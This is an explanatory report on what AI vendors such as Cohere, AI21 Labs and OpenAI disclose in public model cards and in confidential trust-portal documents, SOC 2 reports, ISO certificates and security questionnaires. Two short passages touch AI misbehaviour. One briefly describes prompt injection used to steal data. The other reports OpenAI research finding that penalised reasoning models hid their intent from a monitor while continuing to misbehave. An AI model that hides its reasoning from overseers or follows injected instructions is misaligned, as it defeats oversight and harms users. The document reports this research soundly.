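# Private safety documentation for enterprise customers and public model cards: what AI vendors such as Cohere and AI21 Labs disclose, and to whom

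## What are the two channels, and which companies use them?

Companies that sell large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply) share safety and security information through two channels. They publish some of it for anyone to read, mostly in a model card or a system card. They give the rest to customers and likely customers through a web page that lists documents, answers to a buyer's questions, and the contract. They share much of this private material only with readers who have agreed to keep it confidential. The balance between the two channels matters most for vendors that sell mainly to businesses, such as the Canadian company Cohere and, until May 2026, the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Such vendors have few buyers, who can insist on answers, and most people never knowingly use their models.

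### Documents for the public and documents for buyers

A model card is a short public document that describes a model's design, intended use, limits and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a card of a page or two accompany each trained model. The paper puts most emphasis on reporting test results separately for different groups, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate for one age group or one sex. It includes sample cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores how toxic a comment is. The intended readers range from software developers and policymakers to the people whom a model's output affects.

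A system card is a longer document in which a developer reports on a model's safety testing and safeguards, usually at release. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous answers out of the model before launch, and what OpenAI did to make such answers rarer. Companies use the two names loosely. Anthropic called its long 2024 document on the Claude 3 models a model card, so a document's content is a better guide to its type than its title.

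In *FactSheets* (2019), Matthew Arnold, Rachel Bellamy, Michael Hind and colleagues at IBM proposed that the supplier of an AI service fill in a factsheet on its purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. A customer would examine the factsheet before building on the service. The idea came from the supplier's declaration of conformity, used in older industries such as telecommunications equipment, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. A factsheet covers the whole service a customer buys, which may contain several models, whereas a model card covers one model.

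A member of the public who reads a model card has no claim on the developer and can do little more than compare the card with others or try the model. A buyer can also ask for more information, hold the supplier to what it declared, and spend the money elsewhere. Suppliers will tell buyers things that would be unwise to publish, such as weaknesses that a hired attacker found. IBM's proposal did not depend on secrecy, though. Confidentiality entered the private channel from business software purchasing, where vendors had long guarded their audit reports.

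### One purchase, step by step

Suppose that a bank wants an assistant to answer its employees' questions from internal documents, and that it is considering Cohere.

The bank's staff start with the product pages, technical documentation, model card and rules of use, which anyone can read, including journalists and competitors. Cohere's *Usage Policy*, one of these public documents, applies to every user of the company's products and sets extra requirements for customers who build their own applications. Cohere reserves the right to restrict, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks it.

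A trust portal is a vendor's web page that lists its certifications and controls and releases documents to customers, some only on request. Cohere and AI21 each call theirs a Trust Center. A copy of Cohere's page from 26 October 2026 lists a SOC 2 Type II report (an accountant's report on its security controls), answers to questions about the EU AI Act, and the reports of two penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone can read the list, so outsiders can see that one penetration test report concerns Cohere's programming interface and the other its web application, but they can't see what the testers found.

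To read the SOC 2 report, the bank must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep its contents confidential. Cohere asks for a mutual NDA, which binds both sides. It also asks for an NDA before sending its data processing addendum, the part of the contract that covers personal data.

OpenAI doesn't require a signature to view the copy of its *SOC 2 Report* on a compliance site run by the software company Salesforce. The terms take effect as soon as someone views the material, and the viewer also accepts them on behalf of an employer. The copy is presumably there for Salesforce customers whose products run on OpenAI's models. People who have no contract with OpenAI can therefore read its confidential report, as long as they accept the terms.

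The bank's security team now knows more than the public does, but an ordinary NDA bars it from sharing what it learned. If the accountant found a control that failed, the bank can press Cohere to fix it or decide not to buy, but it cannot warn other potential buyers.

The bank then sends a security questionnaire, a list of questions that a vendor answers in confidence before the buyer signs. Cohere has chosen what to show until this point, but now the bank chooses what to ask, including how often the model gives harmful answers. Only that bank receives the reply, so another customer with the same question has to ask separately.

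Some of these answers become promises in the contract, and those left out are harder to enforce. Usually only the two parties hold the signed copy, and the documents can differ between customers. For example, US health privacy law requires a contract called a business associate agreement when a supplier handles patient data. Cohere states on its Trust Center that it may sign one when it develops a custom model for a customer, and that the agreement does not cover its hosted products.

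Once the bank starts using the model, it may know more about the model's behaviour than Cohere does. How much Cohere can see depends on where the model runs. If the bank uses the hosted service, its requests pass through Google servers in the United States, and Cohere can review customer data to fix a problem. In some circumstances Cohere will set up the service to delete the data immediately after processing, but it warns that this makes certain problems harder to deal with.

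In a private deployment, the model runs on the customer's own machines or private cloud, where the vendor cannot see how it is used. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from such deployments. If that estimate is even roughly right, Cohere cannot directly see how customers use the models that bring in most of its revenue. It learns of a harmful answer in a private deployment only if somebody reports it. In its Usage Policy, Cohere asks users to report violations, expressly including those in the model's outputs, to a dedicated safety address. The bank decides what to tell its employees and any clients the assistant serves.

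Any document that reaches a regulator does so under a separate legal duty or because a supervisor questions the bank, not through any of these steps.

### The companies

OpenAI uses both channels, even though its best-known product is the consumer chatbot ChatGPT. It publishes system cards and runs a trust portal where visitors can request its SOC 2 report. Cohere and AI21, by contrast, have sold mainly to organisations, so most of their paying customers can ask for the private documents. Researchers have tried to measure whether the two companies publish less as a result.

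Cohere is a Toronto company founded in 2019. In a press release of 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) described itself as a provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments", where "sovereign" means roughly that the customer or its country controls the data and the machines. The release announced the first part of a Series E, a late round of private investment. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for as much as C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Cohere would not disclose how much investors had committed, though its finance chief told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Bloomberg's valuation of US$20.5 billion excludes the new money. Adding the full round of about US$5 billion brings it into line with the Canadian figure, which therefore assumes the round will fill.

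Canada's government is investing up to $1.14 billion, which gives it a financial stake in a company whose models its departments may buy and its officials may one day have to examine.

Cohere has 300 customers, including the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and the accounting firm PwC. That is 20 times as many as a year earlier. Including prospective buyers who signed an NDA but did not become customers, the organisations that have read Cohere's confidential documents probably number in the hundreds, while anyone can read a model card on the open web.

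Cohere also appears to have merged with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. It announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Schwarz Group, a major Aleph Alpha shareholder and the owner of the Lidl supermarkets, had committed $600 million in financing. On 16 September Cohere announced a definitive agreement, still subject to final regulatory approvals, for a combined business of more than 1,000 employees with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. On 13 November, in one sentence of a post about two other acquisitions, Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among four deals it had completed during the year, though a notice of the closing would be firmer evidence. If the merger has closed, one of Cohere's two headquarters is now in the European Union.

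AI21, by contrast, is giving up selling models on their own. Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded the company in 2017, and for several years it sold language models to businesses, most recently the Jamba family. In May 2026 it told employees about the change and said it would shrink from about 180 people to roughly 70, as Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff* reported. Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* quoted the company's explanation that its models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". Talks on a sale to the cloud company Nebius had ended, although the two companies signed a cooperation deal. AI21 now concentrates on Maestro, a system that chooses which models and tools an AI agent should use to balance cost, speed and accuracy. The remaining staff will keep improving the models' algorithms.

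AI21's documents are therefore evidence of how a vendor behaved while it sold models. Gaps in them today may exist because the company has 110 fewer people and a different product, so it would be unfair to assume that every outdated page reflects a decision to withhold information.

### Security and model safety

Vendors use words like "trust" and "responsible" for two separate concerns, security and model safety. Security is about whether someone can break into the computer systems or take data, while model safety is about how the model behaves, even when nobody has broken in.

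The bank's assistant could fail in security or in model safety. It would be a security failure if an attacker stole a password, got into the hosted service and copied a month of employees' questions, including client names, even if the model had answered every question well. An employee might also ask how to split a payment to avoid the bank's money-laundering checks, and the assistant might explain. That would be a model safety failure, because the model did something harmful without any breach of security.

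Different tests catch security holes and harmful model behavior. Cohere's Trust Center lists a penetration test by an outside firm at least once a year, which might well find a hole that lets an attacker in. Checking whether the model helps with money laundering requires a safety evaluation, which tests what a model does or can do that might cause harm. A good result on either test is not evidence about the other problem.

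Some failures involve both security and model behavior. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker steals private data by hiding instructions in a document that the assistant later reads and follows. Cohere's appointments in November 2026 also cover both areas. Jaya Baloo, as chief information security officer, oversees security across the company, while Stanislav Fort, as vice president for AI security, joins the people who research and train the models.

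Marketing tends to blur the line between how a company manages its AI work and how its models behave. In *ISO 42001*, a post about its certificate under the international standard for managing AI work, AI21 Labs assured customers that it built its systems with "high ethical and security standards in mind". The certificate concerns how the organisation runs its AI work, so a buyer cannot learn from it how often Jamba gives a harmful answer. AI21 Labs was more exact in a post about its SOC 2 report, where it made a claim only about security, writing that customers "rely on us daily to protect their business data".

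The controls that a visitor could read on Cohere's Trust Center, in the copy of 26 October 2026, range from encryption and backups to staff performance reviews, and none of them is a test of what the models produce.

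## What does a customer find in a trust portal?

On 26 October 2026, Cohere's *Trust Center* showed seven compliance badges, ten documents, the names of nine outside companies that handle customer data, answers to common questions, and 49 security controls in eleven groups. The lists of documents, companies and controls each ended in a "View all" link, so the full lists may be longer.

### What Cohere shows a visitor

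Similar-looking badges refer to different kinds of evidence. The SOC 2 Type II badge refers to an accountant's report. The badges for ISO 27001, a standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, refer to certificates from outside auditors. Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed scheme for basic protections such as firewalls and software updates. At its standard level, a company answers questions about itself and an assessor reviews the answers.

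The other three badges stand for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. These laws apply to the companies they cover with or without a badge, and none of the ten documents is a certificate for any of them, so the badges are best read as Cohere's statements about itself.

The documents in Cohere's trust portal are the SOC 2 report, two ISO certificates, Cyber Essentials certificates for Cohere Inc. and Cohere UK, two penetration test reports, rules for outside researchers who look for security holes, data commitments to enterprise customers, and answers to questions about the EU AI Act. Cohere states no conditions of access apart from the NDAs for the SOC 2 report and the data processing addendum. It gives no terms for the penetration test reports, though vendors seldom share those with strangers.

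Visitors can sometimes read a conclusion but not the document behind it. Cohere writes in its FAQ that, with help from EU lawyers, it assessed transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States and found them compatible with the GDPR. The FAQ lists some safeguards, such as encryption and access controls, but the assessment is not among the ten documents.

The nine outside companies are subprocessors, suppliers that may handle customers' data on Cohere's behalf, and all are in the United States. Google Cloud provides the servers, Vercel hosts the web application and Sendgrid sends email. Fullstory, which Cohere labels a software delivery platform, sells tools that record how people use a website. The list gives only each company's name, function and location, so a cautious buyer would ask whether Fullstory ever receives the text of a prompt.

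The controls fall under change management, availability, organisational management, confidentiality, vulnerability management, incident response, risk assessment, network security, access security, physical security and communications. Organisational management has eleven controls and physical security has one. Eighteen of the 49 controls are written policies, such as one on passwords and access. Others are scheduled tasks. For example, staff restore a backup at least once a year to check that it works.

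Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, monitors the controls continuously. Such software can check whether a database has encryption switched on or an employee has accepted a policy, but it is less useful for judging whether managers follow the code of conduct.

None of the 49 controls concerns what a model writes. The closest one requires staff to test software changes before release, but Cohere does not say whether a new model version counts as a software change, or what the test would be. Its formal risk assessments cover fraud and threats to security, availability and confidentiality, but do not list harm from a model's answers.

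Cohere's public web page *Industry-leading AI security and data protection*, in a copy dated 4 March 2026, states that the company evaluates its models against internal and external benchmarks and simulates attacks on its systems. The page gives no results, but it still discloses slightly more about model testing than the controls visible in the Trust Center.

### How accountants produce a SOC 2 report

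SOC reports date from 2011 and follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A company that hands its data to a payroll processor or a cloud provider can't easily inspect the supplier's systems, and the supplier can't let every customer in to look. Instead, one accounting firm examines the supplier, and the customers read its report.

In a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and accountants judge those controls against AICPA criteria. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor decides which categories to include, so SOC 2 reports can differ widely in scope. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest report covers every category except processing integrity. Cohere does not name its categories on its Trust Center, but its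 controls refer several times to security, availability and confidentiality, so its report probably covers those.

Processing integrity, the category that sounds closest to a model's answers, concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. An accountant would measure that against the vendor's promises, and few vendors promise that a language model's answers will be true.

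In a Type I report, accountants assess how the vendor had designed its controls as of a single date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. One of Cohere's controls, for example, is that people lose access to its systems when they leave the company. To test it, an accountant might pick 25 names from a list of everyone who left during the year and compare each person's last day with the day their account closed. If two accounts had stayed open for a month, the accountant would record an exception.

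After the tests, the accountants give an overall opinion. It can be favourable despite a few exceptions, so a buyer has to read the test results to find out whether there were any. Worse failures lead to a qualified opinion, in which the accountants set out what the vendor did not achieve, or to an adverse one. The vendor still has a SOC 2 report in either case, which is one reason to be careful with the phrase "SOC 2 compliant". Cohere uses the phrase for its API platform (the hosted service that customers' software calls). The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* pointed out in February 2026 that accountants never use the term "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination.

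The report also covers only a past period. OpenAI's latest covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the previous one covered the first half of 2025, leaving no gap. But a customer who signs in December 2026 has no test results for the months since June.

Scope matters even more for Cohere, whose security page mentions SOC 2 only in connection with the API platform. If most of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, as Sacra estimates, the SOC 2 report mainly describes a service that brings in a small part of its income. Cohere's controls on how it writes and tests software may still matter to a bank that runs a model on its own machines, but the bank's staff have to secure those machines.

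The SOC 2 report could help the bank find out whether Cohere limited which employees could access the servers that run the model behind the bank's assistant, but not whether the model would explain how to get around money-laundering checks.

The accounting profession restricts who may use a SOC 2 report because readers should know enough about the vendor's system and services to understand it, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. The restriction has little to do with trade secrets. *Effective SOC reporting*, a guide from the accounting firm RSM Canada, includes existing customers, prospective customers and regulators among the possible readers. The vendor adds the NDA separately. A regulator could therefore be a proper reader of Cohere's report, but would still have to ask for it.

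A SOC 3 report is the public version of a SOC 2 report. Accountants use the same criteria for both, according to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), but a SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests and their results. A journalist could use one to read an accountant's opinion of Cohere's controls, but would not learn about individual exceptions. The ten documents visible in Cohere's trust portal on 26 October 2026 did not include a SOC 3 report.

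### The two ISO certificates

To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company has to run a system for managing information security. The company identifies what it needs to protect, assesses the risks, chooses controls, checks its own work and corrects what goes wrong. An outside certification body audits the system. The certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

An ISO 27001 certificate gives little beyond the company's name, the scope and the dates. The statement of applicability is more useful because it lists which of the standard's controls the company applies and which it leaves out. OpenAI's portal includes this statement, but the only ISO 27001 item on Cohere's visible list is the certificate. If the scope includes the model's trained parameters, a buyer can learn from the certification whether the vendor has a process for protecting them from theft. The buyer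 would need a safety evaluation to learn whether the model repeats personal details from its training data.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* describes it as a standard for establishing, running and continually improving a management system. A company has to assign responsibility, keep records, review its work and consider how its AI systems could affect people, but the standard does not set a score that a model must reach.

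Suppose one vendor decides its model may give useful help on no more than 2% of a set of money-laundering questions, while another sets the limit at 10%. If both run the test, record the results and act on them as their procedures require, both could get the certificate. A customer who saw only the certificates could not tell which model was safer. The certificate does show that a vendor has a process for assessing the harm its models might do, which has some value because a company without one may not have checked for that harm.

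Cohere (2025) announced its two ISO certificates on 27 June. AI21 Labs wrote that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered its whole range, from the Jamba models to browser plugins, and that it "validates the security, reliability, and ethical standards" of those products. That claim is too strong for a certificate about management. The same post mentioned research with 500 test cases on how Jamba handles complex tasks but gave no scores, which would have been better evidence of reliability than the certificate.

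An audit that examines AI products more directly may be coming. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Its usefulness to buyers will depend on whether auditors test the systems' outputs or once again test the vendor's procedures.

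### What a penetration test report contains

In a penetration test, the vendor and a security firm first agree on which systems the testers may attack, for how long and by what methods. The testers then look for ways in. A full report describes each weakness, how serious it is and how to fix it, and the firm may later check the repairs.

Cohere commits to tracking critical and high-risk findings from its yearly test until it resolves them. It makes no such commitment for medium and low-risk findings, so a buyer might ask how Cohere handles those.

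A penetration test document may also contain less than a buyer expects. Salesforce's compliance site offers a file, under the title *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, about a test of OpenAI's systems between 11 and 15 December 2023. The file covers the scope of the test but gives no details of vulnerabilities or findings. Cohere labels its two documents test "results", which suggests that they contain more, but only readers who have obtained them can confirm this.

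The bank could learn from a good report on Cohere's API whether the testers managed to read another customer's prompts. It would not normally learn how the model answers harmful questions from an employee who is authorized to use it. Prompt injection involves both security and model behavior, and whether the testers tried it depends on the agreed scope.

### An example: patients' notes

An American hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes will find a HIPAA badge on Cohere's Trust Center, with a note directing readers to the FAQ.

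No official certificate backs a HIPAA badge. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explains in *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* that it does not recognise private certifications under the law's Security Rule. HHS also says in *Instead of entering into a contract, can business associates self-certify* (2002) that a certificate cannot replace the business associate agreement the hospital needs with its supplier.

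The hospital's staff then open the FAQ. Cohere signs the agreement only for custom models, and only after reviewing the intended use. It also tells enterprise customers not to submit personal health information through its hosted service, so despite the badge, the hospital can't send patients' notes to the standard hosted product.

The hospital could run the model itself. Plushcap's *HIPAA Business Associate agreements for custom model development*, a machine-written summary of a Cohere blog post, reports that Cohere considers private deployments suitable for health organisations without a business associate agreement. Presumably Cohere never receives the data, so no agreement is needed. If the hospital uses a model through another company's managed cloud service, it needs an agreement with that company.

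Cohere's technical documentation makes the position less clear. A copy of Cohere's *Compliance* from 27 October 2026, one day after the Trust Center copy, describes Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted product that processes data in a protected part of the hardware that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see into. Cohere presents this as "supporting safeguards" for health information and does not mention a business associate agreement on the page.

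Encryption alone does not remove the need for a business associate agreement. HHS treats a cloud provider that holds encrypted patient data as a business associate even if it has no key, because encryption protects privacy but does not ensure that the data stay intact and available. Under that guidance, the hospital would probably need an agreement to use Model Vault Encrypted, but Cohere's FAQ excludes hosted products from the agreements it offers. Cohere may have separate arrangements for this product, which the hospital should get in writing before it sends any notes.

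A hospital that searches the web may also find a much broader promise from an unrelated company called Cohere. *Putting security first*, a page on that company's site, Cohere.io, describes it as "HIPAA compliant" and ready to sign a standard agreement. The company was a six-person customer-support business that Ramp, a finance software company, later bought.

Other vendors do offer agreements for hosted models. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* explains how the owner of a Claude Enterprise account can switch on a HIPAA setting and accept the agreement. A standard Enterprise plan isn't covered until the owner does this. OpenAI has a healthcare addendum that covers some parts of its hosted API. Cohere is more restrictive than either, but it discloses the restriction in a public FAQ.

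All of these agreements concern what the supplier does with patient data. A model that omits a penicillin allergy from a summary has failed on safety, and the hospital could not have learned from the HIPAA badge how likely that was.

### AI21 and OpenAI

AI21's Trust Center is harder to compare, because three web searches on 6 December 2026 found no copy of the portal. A public documentation page, AI21 Labs' *Jamba*, links to the Trust Center and lists the company's credentials as SOC 2, ISO 27001 and two related standards, ISO 27017 (security in cloud services) and ISO 27018 (personal data in public clouds). The list omits ISO/IEC 42001, which AI21 had announced in its blog post. The omission may be an oversight, or the certificate may have lapsed. A customer would need to see the certificate's dates to know which.

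AI21 Labs also wrote that SOC 2 requires yearly validation of its security practices. The company has since lost more than half its staff and might find a yearly audit harder to keep up, so the date of its last report matters too.

AI21's documentation page describes some of the models' limitations alongside these credentials. A reader can see both without signing anything, but cannot get the audit report itself that way.

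In a copy from 9 November 2026, OpenAI's portal resembled Cohere's in most respects, with audits, certificates and a reward scheme for people who report security holes. OpenAI goes further than Cohere by publicly stating the period and categories its SOC 2 report covers, though only customers with an account can open the report there. OpenAI says its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its consumer products, business products and models.

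The visible text of OpenAI's portal named no system card. Its one item about model behaviour was an announcement of OpenAI's research on detecting misbehaviour in reasoning models. The researchers used one language model to monitor another's written reasoning. They found that penalising "bad thoughts" mostly led the monitored model to hide its intent, and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI published this work on its public blog. OpenAI therefore gives information about security mainly to customers and information about model behaviour mainly to the public. Cohere's portal also contains security information. Whether Cohere's customers are worse informed than OpenAI's about model behaviour depends on what Cohere publishes elsewhere and tells buyers who ask.

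### How reliable are the audits?

The accounting profession raised doubts about SOC 2 reports in 2026. Dozens of software companies now help vendors prepare for the examination by collecting evidence automatically. Accountants welcome the time this saves, but the Journal of Accountancy reported in February that some of these companies promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports.

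Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Critics also worry that a hurried accountant will just ask whether a control works and accept the client's answer. These critics sell slower and more expensive examinations, so they have a commercial interest in making these complaints. The software companies respond that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

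In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explained how a business relationship with a software company can compromise an accountant's independence. The company might sell the examination as part of a package and set the accountant's fee, or impose a deadline regardless of how much evidence the accountant needs. Some contracts forbid either side to disparage the other, which could discourage the accountant from telling the client about a problem with the software. If no safeguard can deal with a serious threat to independence, the AICPA's rules require the accountant to turn down the work.

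The most serious allegations concern Delve, an American start-up that sold compliance software. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without a proper check. An opinion article in Corporate Compliance Insights, written by the head of another vendor, reported the group's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

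Delve denied wrongdoing and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. Infinity Compliance quotes it as saying, "We have never signed an audit report." The leaked material reportedly consisted of drafts, and drafts from one software tool might well share much of their standard text. Identical test results would be much harder to explain, particularly if someone wrote them before an auditor had done any testing. The Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, called the situation "still unfolding". Delve has no known connection to Cohere or AI21.

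The AICPA responded in May with new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. If a firm's SOC 2 reports have the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client, reviewers are to treat the examinations as failing professional standards. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warned that reviewers often can't spot this from a single file. When they see signs of trouble, such as an implausibly quick examination, they may now compare about five reports from different partners in the firm. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients early in the process.

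None of this shows how many SOC 2 reports are poor, but it gives a buyer reason to check who wrote a report and whether the tests fit the vendor's business. A report on a company like Cohere would be a bad sign if it could equally describe a payroll processor.

Confidentiality makes copied reports harder to catch, because readers under NDA can't show a report to someone who holds a similar one, though a large bank can compare the reports of its own suppliers. Visitors to Cohere's Trust Center can't look up the accounting firm's record, because the page they see doesn't name the firm.

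## What do security questionnaires ask about a model's behaviour?

Vendors usually answer security questionnaires in confidence, but several organisations publish the blank forms that buyers use. Most questions on these forms are about security and data. Some are about whether the vendor tests its model, but very few require it to report the results.

### The blank forms

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards, publishes a questionnaire for AI products called the AI-CAIQ. It is based on the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 controls, or measures for running AI systems securely. The current questionnaire has 320 questions, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). Thirteen of the controls cover the security of the model itself, including protection against poisoned training data and theft of the model's parameters.

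Vendors answer each question yes or no, and the form has space to justify the answer and give evidence. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) includes the question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?"

Colleges and universities have their own form, the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). EDUCAUSE, a non-profit for technology in higher education, created it with other groups in 2016. The current version, 4.1.6, has 321 questions in seven sections, according to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*. Near the start, vendors must state whether their product has AI features or will get them within 12 months, as a checklist from the security company UpGuard (2026) shows.

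Shared Assessments, a membership organisation, sells the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), so most of its questions are not public. *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* (Braidwood, 2026) refers to an AI section in the 2024 edition, but outsiders would have to buy the form to count its questions. ProcessUnity, which sells software for checking suppliers, has published some of the wording of its own assessment. The company added eight AI controls in March 2026, and one of the assessment's questions begins, "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions". A vendor could truthfully answer yes without running a safety evaluation on any of those versions.

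City staff in San José found vendors "hesitant to provide the information" they wanted on privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition. In March 2024 the coalition published its AI FactSheet, a short form with open questions that vendors can't answer with a yes or no. The coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025.

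Some buyers write their own forms. The *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) from the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, is for products whose generative AI features a customer cannot fully switch off. It supplements the ACLU's usual security and privacy reviews with questions on subjects such as bias, copyright and environmental impact.

### How many questions are about behaviour?

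In the count below, a question falls under data handling and security if it is mainly about where data come from, who can use them, or how the vendor protects its systems. A question counts as asking for a test result only if a full answer must include a test finding, such as an error rate. A question falls under severe misuse if it mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks or similar harm.

| Form | Questions | Data handling and security | Require a model test result | Severe misuse |
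|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | 320 | About 230 (estimate) | None, since yes or no is a full answer | No section on it |
| HECVAT 4.1.6 | 321 | Most of the 289 outside the AI section | At most 32 | Not among the reported AI topics |
| GovAI FactSheet | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 22 items, not counting the spaces for the vendor's and product's names. Two are about data and security, and two call for test results. For one of the items on test results, the vendor has to name its performance measures and then answer, "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" For the other, it has to state whether anyone has studied the system's bias, accuracy or unequal effects on different groups, and supply the methods and results.

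Nine more items on the FactSheet are about the system's behaviour or testing but don't require a result. For example, a vendor can answer "What biases does the tool exhibit and how does it handle that bias?" from general impressions. The remaining nine cover topics such as the product's purpose, updates and accessibility.

The AI-CAIQ figure is an estimate based on the number of controls in each domain, or section, of the matrix. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the previous version's 243 controls. Of these, 178 are in 13 domains that deal mainly with protecting systems and data, such as encryption, access rights and data centres. Another 37 cover audits, governance and suppliers. The remaining 28 cover the security of applications and models, where most questions about behaviour should be. If the 320 questions follow the same proportions, about 230 are on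 protecting systems and data and fewer than 40 are on applications and models.

A comparison by the alliance supports this. Bregkou found that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, by design leaves 97 of the matrix's controls to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These controls concern things like buildings, staff and employees' devices, so nearly two-fifths of the matrix covers ordinary company security that any software supplier would need.

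Even the 28 controls on applications and models are not all about behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the wording of the first 11 application controls, and eight of them cover conventional matters such as fixing software vulnerabilities. The other three require a vendor to screen the model's inputs, screen its outputs, and limit what AI agents can do. Some controls elsewhere in the matrix concern behaviour, though. Tripwire, a security company, mentions bias and fairness checks among the governance and ethics controls.

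The control on outputs comes closest to the questions a bank might have about harmful answers. The vendor should filter or block "unwanted behaviour", as defined by its own policies and the law. A vendor whose policies didn't mention money laundering could answer yes even if its model helped with it. Under the more demanding auditing guidelines, auditors should confirm that the vendor regularly attacks its own model to find unsafe outputs and fixes what it finds. A customer who receives only the completed questionnaire has to rely on the vendor's own statement that it does this.

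None of the 18 domains is about severe misuse, although one or two of the 320 questions might mention it. According to an unsigned page on stateofai.pages.dev, the HECVAT has 32 questions on AI and 69 on privacy, and its generative AI questions cover protection of training data, checks on outputs, and bias. If the count of AI questions is right, at most a tenth of the form can be about a model's behaviour.

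These gaps have reasonable explanations. Buyers developed the forms to check companies that held their data, and a single form has to work for many kinds of product. A university buying a tutoring program, for example, has little use for the error rate of a program that reads invoices. Buyers also tend to ask about harm to themselves. A bank's staff are unlikely to ask an assistant for help with a biological weapon, so the bank has little commercial reason to ask how the model would respond.

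### How vendors answer, and who checks

Large vendors get the same questions repeatedly, so they reuse their answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives customers a completed HECVAT with approved answers. The University of Massachusetts encourages reuse by asking suppliers of AI products for one completed HECVAT instead of sending separate questionnaires from different departments.

Reusing a stored answer works well for a question about encryption, because the answer may stay the same for years. But a new version of a model can behave differently, and a stored answer may describe a version that the vendor no longer sells. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* tells vendors to update the form at least once a year, but a language model may be replaced sooner than that. EDUCAUSE also used to help colleges find completed forms through a shared index. Many of those forms had become outdated,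 according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*.

AI now helps both to write questionnaire answers and to review them. Compliance-software companies such as Vanta sell tools that draft answers from a vendor's policies and past questionnaires. In August 2026 EDUCAUSE (2026) ran an online session that taught university staff to analyse HECVAT answers with generative AI and come up with follow-up questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted tool uses a language model to check the quality of vendors' answers, as IT Brief New Zealand's *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks* reported. Such a check can catch an explanation that is vague or doesn't support the vendor's "yes", but it can't show whether the vendor does what it claims, because the tool examines only the answers.

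The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes more than one level of assurance. At Level 1 the vendor assesses itself, with or without the automated check. Level 2 adds an independent assessment, usually as an extension of an ISO certification or a SOC 2 examination. A buyer should therefore ask which level a vendor has reached before giving its answers much weight.

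### Evidence on the quality of answers

The best evidence comes from the GovAI FactSheet. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

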